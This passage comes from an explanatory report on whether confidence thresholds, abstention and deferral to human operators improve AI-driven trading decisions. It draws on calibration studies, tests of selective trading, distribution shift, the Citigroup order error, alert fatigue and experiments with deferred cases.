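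Yang and colleagues' models did much better, but each received current market prices along with recent news, so a model could stay well calibrated by keeping its predictions close to the price. Sports made up 76 percent of the events.

Models also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. For *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models 1,000 questions about future quantities, requesting ranges that should contain the true number 90 percent of the time. The best model's ranges contained it 79.1 percent of the time. A firm that relied on such ranges to limit its risk would see outcomes outside them at least twice as often as planned. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found that on estimation questions, ranges meant to contain the answer 99 percent of the time did so only 65 percent of the time. A conformal adjustment raised this to 99 percent.

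*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models on multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose a model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average across a range of tasks.

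The form of the prompt can even reverse the error. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), two Claude Sonnet models prompted for a narrative gave a 50 percent probability to events that happened 80 percent of the time. A firm therefore has to measure calibration on its own task, and again whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

### Setting a threshold with an error bound

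Once a firm has a confidence score, it needs a threshold for accepting predictions. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, searches for the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping the error rate among them below a chosen target. It uses m past cases with known outcomes and δ, the acceptable chance that the true error rate exceeds the target.

1. Sort the cases by confidence score.
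2. Use the score in the middle as a trial threshold, and count the errors among the n cases at or above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. Repeat this k times, where k is the base-2 logarithm of m, rounded up.

If there were e errors, the bound b is the solution of

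Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k, summed over j from 0 to e.

If the true error rate were b, the probability of seeing e or fewer errors would be only δ/k. The algorithm divides δ by k because each threshold it tries is another chance to get a low error count by luck.

This worked well on images. A network with an error rate of about 6.5 percent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, was given a target error rate of 1 percent, with δ = 0.001. It accepted 78.6 percent of new pictures and misclassified 0.92 percent of those.

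Trading errors are much more frequent, which makes the bound loose. Suppose a firm has 1,000 past signals, so k is 10, and a trial threshold accepts 400 of them, 160 of which were wrong. The observed error rate is 40 percent, but with δ = 0.001 the bound is about 49 percent. With ten times as many signals, the bound would still be about 43 percent. The firm could not guarantee an error rate below 40 percent from either sample.

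The guarantee also assumes that all cases come independently from the same distribution, which isn't true in a changing market. A score may still rank individual shares by their risk of error, but *When Alpha Breaks* (2026) warns that averaging such scores does not reliably show when the whole model has stopped working.

### An early test on metal futures

In *Trading via Selective Classification*, Chalkidis and Savani (2021) applied the algorithm to futures on gold, silver, copper, platinum and palladium. Their data ran from February 2011 to May 2019 in 30-minute intervals, and the models predicted whether the price would rise or fall in the next interval. They combined four kinds of model with four sets of inputs, for 16 set-ups. In each round, they trained on all earlier data, chose settings on the next two months and tested on the six months after that.

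Keeping only the confident predictions raised accuracy in every set-up. The best result came from an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, whose accuracy rose from 53.7 to 56.5 percent when 38 percent of its predictions were kept. The final threshold was the one that scored best on a general measure of classification quality, not one set to meet a chosen error rate.

Chalkidis and Savani then simulated trading with slippage of 0.3 ticks per contract traded (a tick is the smallest price step). The table shows the Sharpe ratio first without selection, then with it.

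| Model | Inputs 1 | Inputs 2 | Inputs 3 | Inputs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.16 → 0.02 | 0.02 → 0.21 | −0.08 → 0.15 | −0.03 → 0.28 |
| Random forest | −1.60 → −1.61 | −0.61 → −0.57 | −0.61 → −0.03 | −0.75 → −0.41 |
| Feed-forward network | −0.35 → 0.33 | −0.05 → 0.15 | −0.54 → −0.23 | −0.29 → 0.05 |
| LSTM | −0.89 → −0.86 | −0.67 → −0.81 | −0.87 → −0.70 | −0.69 → −0.43 |

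Selection improved the ratio in 13 of the 16 set-ups, but only seven ended above zero, up from two. The highest ratio was 0.33. The most accurate model, the LSTM with the fourth set of inputs, still lost money.

A simple example helps explain why higher accuracy wasn't enough. If every trade wins or loses 10 basis points before costs, a model that is right 53.7 percent of the time earns an average of 0.74 basis points per trade, and one that is right 56.5 percent of the time earns 1.30. But at 38 percent coverage, the second model makes only 38 trades for every 100 made by the first, so its total before costs is 49 basis points instead of 74. Trading selectively gives up some of the profit before costs to save on trading costs. In this example, it does better than trading every signal if each trade costs more than about 0.4 basis points, but still loses money if each costs more than 1.3.

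Trades win and lose different amounts, so a model can be right more often and still lose on the larger moves. Abstaining can also add trading costs. A system that predicts a rise three times in a row buys once and holds, but if it abstains the second time, it sells and has to buy back.

Chalkidis and Savani also tried models with a third answer, "flat", for small price moves. Selection improved all 16 of these set-ups, but only four had a positive Sharpe ratio.

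### What later tests add

Dehkordi and colleagues ran a stricter test, fixing their hypotheses, trading rules and analysis before unlocking the results for January to July 2026. One strategy traded only when the specially trained model's confidence was above a threshold set on 2025 data. It bought or sold at the open and held until the next day's close. Its Sharpe ratio before costs was 1.88, the highest of any strategy they tested.

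After costs of 10 basis points for each purchase or sale, the ratio was −0.38. The strategy earned about 19 basis points a day before costs, but it traded 2.31 times its capital daily, which cost about 23. It would have broken even if each purchase or sale had cost 8.3 basis points. Luck may also explain part of the result before costs, because about 7 of 100 strategies with random signals did at least as well.

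The study also found a problem that a better threshold can't fix. In an analysis done after the results were known, the most confident tenth of one commercial model's readings matched overnight moves of 0.93 of a typical daily move in the predicted direction, against 0.21 for its readings overall. These confident readings had no measurable advantage after the market opened. The score had picked out the important news, but the price had already reacted by the time anyone could trade at the open, and an operator's review would have delayed the trade further.

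Singh and Rezaeimanesh also tested fixed thresholds, which they chose on 2021 data and applied to 2022 and 2023 in 18 combinations of model, score and prompt. With thresholds chosen for financial return, 15 of the 18 results were positive, but none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The scores did not separate good predictions from bad ones well enough. Even trading only the highest-scoring tenth of predictions could have raised accuracy by at most 4 to 9 percentage points, depending on the score.

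Confidence may be more useful for deciding how much to trade. In the same paper, nine models' stated confidence scores set the size of positions held for five days. Correcting the scores and refitting the overall position scale to match added 9.2 percentage points a year to the return, after a deduction for risk. When the corrected and uncorrected versions both also adjusted their positions to recent volatility, the gain fell to 1.6 points, which could be chance. Correcting the scores without refitting the scale cut average volatility from 9.8 to 3.3 percent, so a firm that recalibrates its scores also has to review its position limits.

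Good calibration doesn't guarantee a profit either. Yang and colleagues bet one dollar on each contract that looked cheap given a model's forecast. GPT-5 was better calibrated than the market prices, with an error of 0.042 against 0.069, but bets based on its forecasts returned an average of only 94 cents per dollar. To make money, a forecaster has to be right where the market is wrong, and the market's error has to be larger than the cost of trading. If the model's forecast and the market price both imply a 60 percent chance, there is nothing to gain from trading, even if both are correct.

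### A design that can ask

In all these trading tests, a system with low confidence stays out or trades less, without referring the decision to a person. The results are therefore evidence about abstention, but they don't show whether a person would have done better on the trades the systems skipped.

Torres, Cheng and Huang (2026), in *FinAbstain*, propose a design that includes a person. Separate language-model agents study a company's filings, the news, price patterns and risks, using only documents that were public at the time of the forecast. Another agent checks their claims against the documents. The system then combines six warning signs into one uncertainty score:

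- disagreement between the agents
- contradictions between the documents
- inconsistency across repeated answers
- weak relevance of the documents found
- probabilities spread over several outcomes
- poor recent calibration

If the score is below a threshold, the system makes a forecast. If the score is above the threshold, the system can look for more evidence, abstain, take a smaller position or refer the case to an analyst. When the documents contradict each other too strongly, it must refer the case even if the forecast looks confident.

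Torres and colleagues published the design in July 2026, before running the study. They state that the numbers in their result tables are simulated placeholders, so nobody yet knows whether the design improves forecasts or profits.

Apart from the rule on contradictions, the paper does not specify which of the four responses to use. Keeping the six warning signs separate would help with that choice. If the documents found are barely relevant, the system should search again before involving an analyst. If they contradict each other, an analyst can read them and may find that one is out of date. But if the only warning sign is a forecast close to 50 percent, the system should not trade, as in the earlier case of a noisy price.

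## Why does a confidence threshold fail when the market changes?

A firm sets its confidence threshold using past cases, and the threshold works only as long as high-confidence decisions are right more often than low-confidence ones. After a distribution shift, a change in the market that makes past data a poor guide to present cases, this may no longer hold. The model may then be wrong while its confidence scores stay as high as usual, so the system doesn't stay out of trades or ask an operator any more often.

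### When a higher threshold helps

After a run of bad trades, it is natural to raise the threshold. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which this never lowers accuracy. Let A(t) be the share of correct predictions among those with a score of t or more. A(t) never falls as t rises if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than all the predictions above it combined.

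The proof takes a few lines. Pick two thresholds, s and a higher one, t. The cases at or above s are those at or above t plus those in the band between. If w is the share at or above t, and B is the accuracy in the band, then

A(s) = w A(t) + (1 − w) B.

A(s) is therefore a weighted average of A(t) and B, so it lies between them. Moving from s to t lowers accuracy if B is higher than A(t) and does no harm otherwise.

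Suppose a model gives its highest scores to shares that have risen for months, and the market then turns against those shares:

| Score | Signals | Right before the change | Right after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 500 | 58% | 55% |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 300 | 63% | 52% |
| 0.70 and above | 200 | 70% | 45% |

Before the market changes, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 increases accuracy from 62 to 70 percent. After the change, raising it reduces accuracy from 52 to 45 percent, which increases the average loss from about 1.6 to 3 basis points per trade under the earlier formula of 20p − 12. The total loss is smaller at the higher threshold because the system makes a fifth as many trades, but not trading would avoid the loss entirely.

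A firm can test Doku's condition by grouping past predictions by score and comparing each group's accuracy. This is a good way to find badly built scores. On advertising data from the company Criteo, Doku's hand-tuned scores ranked sessions with a 9.3 percent conversion rate below sessions with a 6.9 percent rate. A model trained on the same inputs restored the right order. But the test requires known outcomes, so the scores in the table would pass it until the market changed.

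### Missing data and changed context

A model may be unsure because it has too little data, for example about a company that listed last month. A confidence score can reflect this because the number of past observations is known. A model may also be wrong because circumstances have changed. If new rules have just altered how a bank makes money, ten years of data on its shares are of little use, but a score that depends on the amount of data will still be high. Doku calls the first problem structural uncertainty and the second contextual uncertainty.

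Doku compared the two on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, using the number of earlier ratings as the confidence score. For users the model had never seen, dropping the least confident quarter of predictions cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points, and the error fell at each step. In another test, the model learned from early ratings and predicted later ones. Dropping the least confident tenth cut the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping a quarter raised it to 1.035, worse than dropping none.

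Other scores did better on the later ratings. Disagreement among five models, trained from different random starting points, cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001. A score based on how recently the user and the film had received ratings cut it from 1.027 to 1.018. Adding the rating counts back to that score removed the benefit, because users with many ratings then scored as safe even when their tastes had changed. Disagreement may help less in trading if the models make the same mistakes, as the three language models in Zhang's stock test did.

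When Doku's model used hospital records to assign patients to care pathways, accuracy rose steadily from 23 percent in the lowest confidence band to 94 percent in the highest. Trained scores also kept the right order on two online shopping datasets and the Criteo data. None of the tests involved trading, and the evidence of failure comes mainly from the later film ratings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar failure in models that interpret satellite images. As the images got worse, dropping the least confident 10 percent of predictions stopped helping, and it made the most overconfident models less accurate.

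### A stock ranker that stopped working

*When Alpha Breaks*, by Ursina Sanderink, studies this problem in share trading. Its model ranks up to 100 AI-related US companies by expected return over the next 20 trading days, relative to a Nasdaq-100 fund. A simulated portfolio buys the top ten and sells the bottom ten short. The data run from February 2016 to February 2025, and Sanderink fixed all settings using only the years before 2024. In 2024, investors' preferences among AI shares shifted, and the average correlation between predicted and actual ranks fell from 0.072 to 0.010.

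Sanderink tested which signals could separate good days, when this correlation was positive, from bad ones. Sanderink scored each signal by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen good day above a randomly chosen bad one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| VIX, an index of expected US share volatility | 0.449 |
| Uncertainty about each share, pooled across shares | About 0.50 |
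| Recent market volatility | 0.596 |
| The ranker's own recent results, with two smaller checks | 0.721 |

The VIX measure may be reversed, because the paper puts VIX near the top of its one-year range in the first half of 2023, when it was lower than for most of 2022. Sanderink's follow-up paper also reports that the ranker did better when VIX was low. Reversing the sign would give an AUROC of 0.551, which is still weak. A volatility index shows how nervous investors are, but a ranker can fail when they are calm and work when they are not.

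A second model estimated the uncertainty about each share by predicting how far the share's actual rank would be from its predicted rank. These estimates were useful for comparing shares. From 2024 on, the most uncertain fifth missed their predicted ranks by an average of 43 percentile points, compared with 25 for the least uncertain fifth. But average uncertainty was slightly lower during the failure of March to July 2024 (0.259) than at other times (0.271), so a rule to ask an operator when average uncertainty was high would not have caught the failure.

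Sanderink (2026) proves in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* that any confidence score that is a fixed function of the model's inputs can miss a market change. If the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes but are distributed as before, the scores are also distributed as before, so no average, spread or other summary of them can distinguish the new market from the old.

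If the inputs do change, detecting the market change becomes possible, but the size of the difference in inputs limits accuracy. Let δ be the largest difference between the two markets in the probability of any set of inputs. When both markets are equally likely, a detector that uses only the confidence scores can be right at most (1 + δ)/2 of the time, or 55 percent when δ = 0.1.

Sanderink checked the result on batches of 10,000 small images. When the images were blurred or otherwise damaged, the average uncertainty score detected the batches where the model failed, with an AUROC of 0.955. When only the correct labels changed and the images stayed the same, the AUROC was exactly 0.500.

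### What the gate cost

The signal with an AUROC of 0.721 needs outcomes as well as inputs. It is mainly a moving average of the ranker's past daily correlations, and the two smaller checks, on changes in the inputs and on disagreement with a second ranker, added only 0.006. Sanderink turned it into a gate, which holds cash whenever the signal is too low. Over 2,218 days, it gave these results:

| | Good days | Bad days |
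|---|---|---|
| Traded | 937 | 234 |
| Stayed out | 527 | 520 |

The ranker had good results on 80 percent of the days when the gate allowed trading, compared with 66 percent of all days. But the gate blocked trading on 1,047 days, 47 percent of the total, and slightly more than half of those were good. In 2018 it blocked trading on 62 percent of days, although the ranker performed well that year, with an average correlation of 0.088.

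The gate also predicts less well than these figures suggest. Each day's "good" or "bad" label came from predictions made 20 trading days earlier, whose results had just become known, and the gate's moving average follows the same series. Consecutive daily values in that series have a correlation of about 0.87. The follow-up therefore calls the AUROC of 0.72 "a persistence measurement". The gate scored only 0.523 when tested against predictions made on the same day, which are the ones a trader would act on.

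It is also unclear whether the gate improved risk-adjusted returns. *When Alpha Breaks* gives Sharpe ratios of 1.877, 1.864 and 0.884 in different places for the same policy, which combined the gate with volatility-based position sizes and a cap on the most uncertain shares. Without the gate, the portfolio's ratio was 2.73. Sanderink says the gated and ungated ratios are not directly comparable, because the gated portfolio earns nothing on the days it stays out. But a firm that used the gate would also give up those days' returns, and the follow-up lists 1.877 beside 2.730 on the same set of monthly returns.

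During the 2024 failure, the full policy reduced the portfolio's largest fall only slightly, from 7.4 to 6.7 percent, and the gate alone did not reduce it.

Sanderink also found that the most uncertain shares tended to be those with the strongest signals, with a median correlation of 0.616 between uncertainty and signal strength. This is partly because the forecasts are ranks. A forecast at the 95th percentile can be off by up to 95 points, but one in the middle can be off by at most 50. Cutting every position in proportion to its uncertainty therefore shrinks the trades that should earn the most. Deferring the most uncertain shares would similarly send many of the strongest signals to the operator and leave the system with the weaker ones.

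The cap was a compromise. It cut positions by 30 percent, but only for the most uncertain 15 percent of shares.

### Results that arrive too late

A firm must wait 20 trading days to learn whether a 20-day prediction was right. In March 2024 the ranker's correlation was already −0.112, but the gate's underlying measure was a normal 0.495 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the system kept trading. The gate's average reading fell below its threshold in April, and by May the system was fully out of the market.

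Averaging adds to the delay. Sanderink's moving average halves the weight of each result every 30 trading days. After a sudden change, the first affected result arrives 20 trading days later, and new results take another 30 to make up half of the average, for a total of ten weeks. A sharp enough drop closes the gate sooner, as it did in 2024.

A shorter average would react faster but produce more false alarms. If a model is right 60 percent of the time, its success rate over 10 trades has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Over 100 trades, the standard error falls to about 5 points, so a drop to 50 percent begins to be distinguishable from chance variation. A system that makes two trades a day needs ten weeks to make 100 trades, plus the time until the last results arrive.

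The follow-up paper shortens the wait by checking each 20-day prediction after five days. It adds up the shortfalls in the ranker's performance and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. For the failures defined in the study, this alarm came a median of 25 trading days before the slower average reacted. The drawback is that a prediction can look wrong after five days and still be right after 20.

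A system should keep making and scoring predictions while it stays out of the market. Otherwise the firm has no new results to help it judge when to start trading again.

### Orders that fill when the signal is wrong

Even when a score ranks signals correctly, the trades can be worse than the signals. Suppose a system expects a rise and, to avoid paying the spread, posts a limit order to buy at the highest bid. Sellers will fill the order if the price falls, but it may go unfilled if the price rises.

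Take 100 signals, of which 60 are right. If half of the right ones and all of the wrong ones fill, the firm makes 30 good trades and 40 bad ones. Only 43 percent of its trades are right, although 60 percent of its signals were. More generally, if signals are right with probability p and a fraction f of the right ones fill, the share of trades that are right is

pf / (pf + 1 − p).

If f is one half, the signals would have to be right 75 percent of the time for 60 percent of the trades to be right.

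The fraction f depends on the market. If prices move away from orders faster, so that only a fifth of the right signals fill, the share of right trades drops from 43 to 23 percent. The model's accuracy and confidence scores stay the same, so you couldn't detect the problem by checking the signals alone.

DeLise (2024), in *The Negative Drift of a Limit Order Fill*, measured this effect in 10-year US Treasury note futures, using a simulator that matches practice orders against live trading. When the price moved against an order, the order filled 99 percent of the time. Otherwise it had a 1.8 percent chance of filling each second. A third of the orders never filled. After a fill, the price moved against the order by an average of 0.45 ticks, nearly the half tick that a limit order is supposed to save compared with trading immediately.

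*Market Simulation under Adverse Selection* (Lalor and Swishchuk, 2024) used the same simulator for four futures contracts, each on one day in April 2024. It counted a fill as adverse if the next price change went against it. For S&P 500 futures, 767 of 941 fills were adverse, and across the four contracts the share ranged from 66 to 89 percent. Both studies confirm how fills happen, but neither tried to predict the price when posting orders, so a firm still has to measure f for its own signals.

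The delay from asking an operator can worsen the selection of trades that fill. Suppose the system proposes buying at no more than $100.02, and the operator approves ten minutes later. If the price has risen to $100.12, the order doesn't fill and the firm misses a good trade. If the price has dropped to $99.90, the order fills, but the lower price is a bargain only if the prediction still holds. This is another reason to recalculate the trade before acting on a late approval.

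A firm can avoid this selection by trading at the market price, but then it pays the spread. If it uses limit orders, it should set its threshold using the results of filled orders rather than the accuracy of its signals.

### Errors that no confidence score can catch

Faults in the model's inputs or in later steps, such as the one in Knight Capital's router, don't lower a confidence score. A coding error can even make the most confident trades the worst ones. If a reversed sign makes the system sell when it should buy, signals that were right 70 percent of the time produce trades that are right 30 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for signals that were right 55 percent of the time. Raising the threshold then selects the trades most likely to lose.

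Data errors can produce high confidence too. When a company splits each share into ten, the price drops by about 90 percent, but shareholders lose nothing. If the data feed doesn't adjust for the split, a model that buys after sharp falls may mistake the drop for a real loss and be very confident in buying. Missing data can have the same effect. The uncertainty model in *When Alpha Breaks* replaces missing inputs with zeros, so a share with no volatility figure would look like one whose price never moves.

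A mistake in order size doesn't change the model's confidence score. Suppose a model is 75 percent confident about buying 1,000 shares at $100, and a later program reads the quantity as 1,000 lots of 100 shares. The order grows from $100,000 to $10 million, but the score is still 75 percent. A limit on order size would stop this order, and so would checking it against the position the firm meant to take. To catch data errors, a firm can compare prices from two suppliers and reject inputs that are missing or out of date.

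### Adjusting the error rate as results arrive

The usual guarantee of conformal prediction doesn't hold in a changing market. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which corrects the method as it runs. Suppose a firm wants its prediction sets to miss the actual outcome 10 percent of the time. It builds each set for an error level a, which starts at 0.10, and updates the level after each outcome:

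new a = a + γ(0.10 − e),

where e is 1 if the set missed and 0 if it did not. The step size γ controls how fast the level moves. With γ = 0.02, a miss lowers a by 0.018 and a success raises it by 0.002. A lower level produces larger sets, so the system abstains or asks more often.

This keeps the long-run error rate near 10 percent even if the market changes. The level can't move far below 0 or above 1, because at 0 the set contains every answer and can't miss, and at 1 it is empty and always misses. The upward and downward updates must nearly cancel out, so after n updates the error rate is within about 1/(γn) of the target. With γ = 0.02, it takes about 1,000 updates to guarantee an error rate within 5 percentage points of the target.

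Late results weaken the guarantee. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that a 20-day delay splits the process into 20 sequences, each updated once every 20 days. Each sequence needs its own 1,000 updates, which takes 20,000 trading days, or about 80 years. This is a worst case, and the error rate can settle much sooner, but a guarantee that takes decades is of little use to a trading firm.

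How much the delay matters also depends on how long market conditions last. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. If errors remain informative for 200 days, a 20-day delay gives a ratio of 0.1, and the feedback is still useful when it arrives. If they remain informative for only five days, the ratio is 4 and the feedback is mostly out of date. In their simulations, the ratio explained performance well when each error partly carried over into the next, but less well when volatility came in clusters or the market switched between states.

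A system can have exactly the intended long-run miss rate and still perform badly for a period. If it misses 2.5 percent of the time in calm markets and 40 percent in crises, and crises take up a fifth of the time, it averages 10 percent. *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (2026) notes that adaptive methods adjust only after the misses have happened. It proposes giving more weight to past periods that resemble the current market, which can help sooner but gives up the long-run guarantee. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) attributes slow adaptation partly to old predictions that no longer fit the current data, and proposes revising them.

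### Recalibration, monitoring and fixed limits

With rolling recalibration, a firm keeps correcting its scores using recent results. In the example of the shares that had risen for months, the system would stop trading the highest-scoring signals, but only after enough results had come in. When Doku recalibrated the film-rating thresholds on each previous block of 5,000 ratings, the average error after dropping 15 percent of cases was 1.032, compared with 1.028 with fixed thresholds. The new thresholds still relied on the number of past ratings, which held no information about whose tastes had changed.

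Monitoring can also trigger responses other than stopping. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) describes a controller that can follow a prediction, bet against it or abstain. In artificial markets where the predictions were useless both to follow and to bet against, it abstained on 82 to 87 percent of decisions. With real signals, removing the controller's gate improved the outcome for one signal, made no difference for another and worsened it for a third.

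Because each of these repairs can fail or come too late, a firm also needs limits on exposure that don't depend on the model's confidence. A firm with $100,000 might allow no more than $10,000 in one share and stop trading for the day after losing $2,000, even if the model is 95 percent confident. Sanderink suggests a similar circuit breaker for the stock ranker, which stops trading once the portfolio has fallen by a set amount. Such limits work whether the problem is a changed market, a wrong price or a programming mistake, as long as the fault doesn't affect the limits themselves.

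A loss limit acts only after the firm has lost money, and prices can jump past it. If a $10,000 holding opens 30 percent lower, the firm has lost $3,000 before it can sell, so it needs a position limit as well. However, position limits reduce profits when the model is right.

Loss limits can also stop a good system. A model that is right on 60 percent of its trades has about a one in four chance of getting 10 or fewer right out of 20, in which case it loses money after the costs given earlier. An operator deciding whether to restart the system can't tell from 20 results whether the market has changed or the losses were bad luck.

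## Do people decide better on the cases they are sent?

The earlier calculations assumed that an operator is right 70 percent of the time on the cases they receive. In experiments in medicine and wildlife photography, people did better than the model on deferred cases, but how the system presented the request affected their answers. None of these experiments involved traders. The best record of a trader responding to a system's warnings comes from an expensive mistake at Citigroup.

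### The Citigroup error

On May 2, 2022, Citigroup's London trading firm received a request to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index. A trader wanted to hedge part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollar value. This created a basket of sell orders worth $444 billion, in 349 stocks across 13 countries. Two UK regulators published their findings in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

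The trader checked the basket's value in one field, which should have multiplied the number of units by the index price of $7,684.40. A data feed had failed, so the system used a default price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million, so carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and overrode the warnings without reading the list. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom and, because of the failed feed, showed only that the total could not be found. Another box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

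| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Reached the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The two regulators count the hard blocks differently. The FCA mentions two because it counts types of limit, one of $2 billion per order and one of 200 million shares per order. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts messages, and 65 of the 711 alerts were hard blocks. Neither notice explains why there were 65 messages for 58 blocked orders. Seven orders may have broken both limits, or the 65 may include the seven orders that the execution system refused later.

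The algorithm was set to spread the sales over the day, which left time to stop them. Within seconds, 284 alerts about large orders appeared on a monitoring screen. The team that normally watched it was on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. That desk did not escalate the alerts. When share prices fell, it called other trading desks and searched the news for the cause. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

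By then the trader had found the mistake. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk screen, expecting a position of plus $1.075 billion, and saw minus $800 million and falling. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. An index of European shares had fallen to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33,880,000, both after a 30 percent discount for settling.

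A person caused this error, and no model's confidence score was involved. The case is relevant to deferral because it is evidence of how people treat warnings, and a deferred trade also reaches the operator as a message on a screen. It also shows the value of a limit that nobody at the desk can override. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on a basket's total value since 2013. The same block in London would have stopped every order, and Citigroup added it there eleven days after the error.

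### Alert fatigue

People who receive many warnings that need no action tend to stop reading them, which is called alert fatigue. Citigroup showed signs of it before 2022. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up about price limits and sent the orders anyway. The trader later said that traders often saw this pop-up because of data problems. This time the orders did have the wrong limits, because of a software change, though the loss was minor. The Prudential Regulation Authority also reports that internal auditors found in 2020 that managers were not monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks.

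Ignoring any single warning can be reasonable when most warnings are false. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 orders contain a serious mistake, and a check flags 9 of them along with 5 percent of the sound orders. The operator gets about 509 warnings, of which only one in 57 is real. If a looser check flags 8 of the mistakes and 0.5 percent of the sound orders, the operator gets about 58 warnings, of which one in seven is real. An operator who reads a third of the 509 warnings catches 3 mistakes, while one who reads all 58 catches 8, so the looser check is better even though it flags fewer mistakes.

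A confidence threshold has the same effect. If a firm sets it so high that the system defers half its trades, most of the deferrals will be routine and the operator will learn to approve them without looking.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output because a system produced it, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, including among experienced radiologists.

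People can also give a system's advice too little weight. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in courts, describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. In another laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

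In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova summarise their experiment, which has the most worrying result for a firm that wants a person to catch rare, large errors. In 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could use estimates from a statistical model or from other people, and the two sets of estimates were almost identical. Some students could adjust the estimate they received.

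Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall, although the drop was not statistically significant for the model's estimates. The students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did, they made smaller changes. A short profile may not have given them enough information to recognise a large error. A trader is more likely to recognise the error in an order for $444 billion, but only if the screen shows the number and the trader reads it.

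### Experiments with deferred cases

Two experiments tested deferral directly. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. A model decided whether each picture contained an animal and deferred the most doubtful 1 percent. It was right on 97.8 percent of the pictures it kept but would have been right on 57.7 percent of those it deferred.

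The researchers showed each of 198 people 80 deferred pictures, chosen so that the model was right on half of them. Each picture came with one of four messages.

| Message | Answers that were right |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | About 56.5% |
| Both | About 59% |

*The last two figures are calculated from averages in the paper.*

People did better when they knew the model had deferred, perhaps because they expected a hard picture and concentrated more. They did worse when they saw its prediction. When they were given only the prediction and it was wrong, they were right 41.9 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

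In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 clinicians on written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. They did three cases without AI, then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The table covers only the predictions the system withheld from the second group.

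| | No AI | Predictions shown | System defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that they understood a deferral was not a prediction about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it as a sign that the condition was absent, or focused on the conditions that had a visible prediction. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the rise in missed treatments.

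An operator at a trading firm might likewise take a deferral as a hint to reject the trade. If operators reject nearly everything they receive, the firm pays for reviews but gets the same result as abstention.

When the system deferred, the rate of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before and by 13 points among the others. The experienced group also contained more physicians and older people, so experience with such tools may not explain the difference.

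Both experiments cast doubt on a common way of evaluating deferral, which inserts people's past answers wherever the model would have deferred. This method assumes that people answer the same way when they know a system has passed them the case.

### Hard cases with little context

Cases that are hard for models are often hard for people too. In the Serengeti experiment, people who didn't see the model's prediction were right on 66.3 percent of the pictures the model got right, but only 50.5 percent of those it got wrong, which is no better than chance.

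Suppose an operator judges 1,000 past signals and is right on 700: 648 of the 900 ordinary ones (72 percent) and 52 of the other 100. If the system defers those 100, the firm expects 70 percent accuracy but gets 52 percent, well below the 62.5 percent needed to break even in the earlier example.

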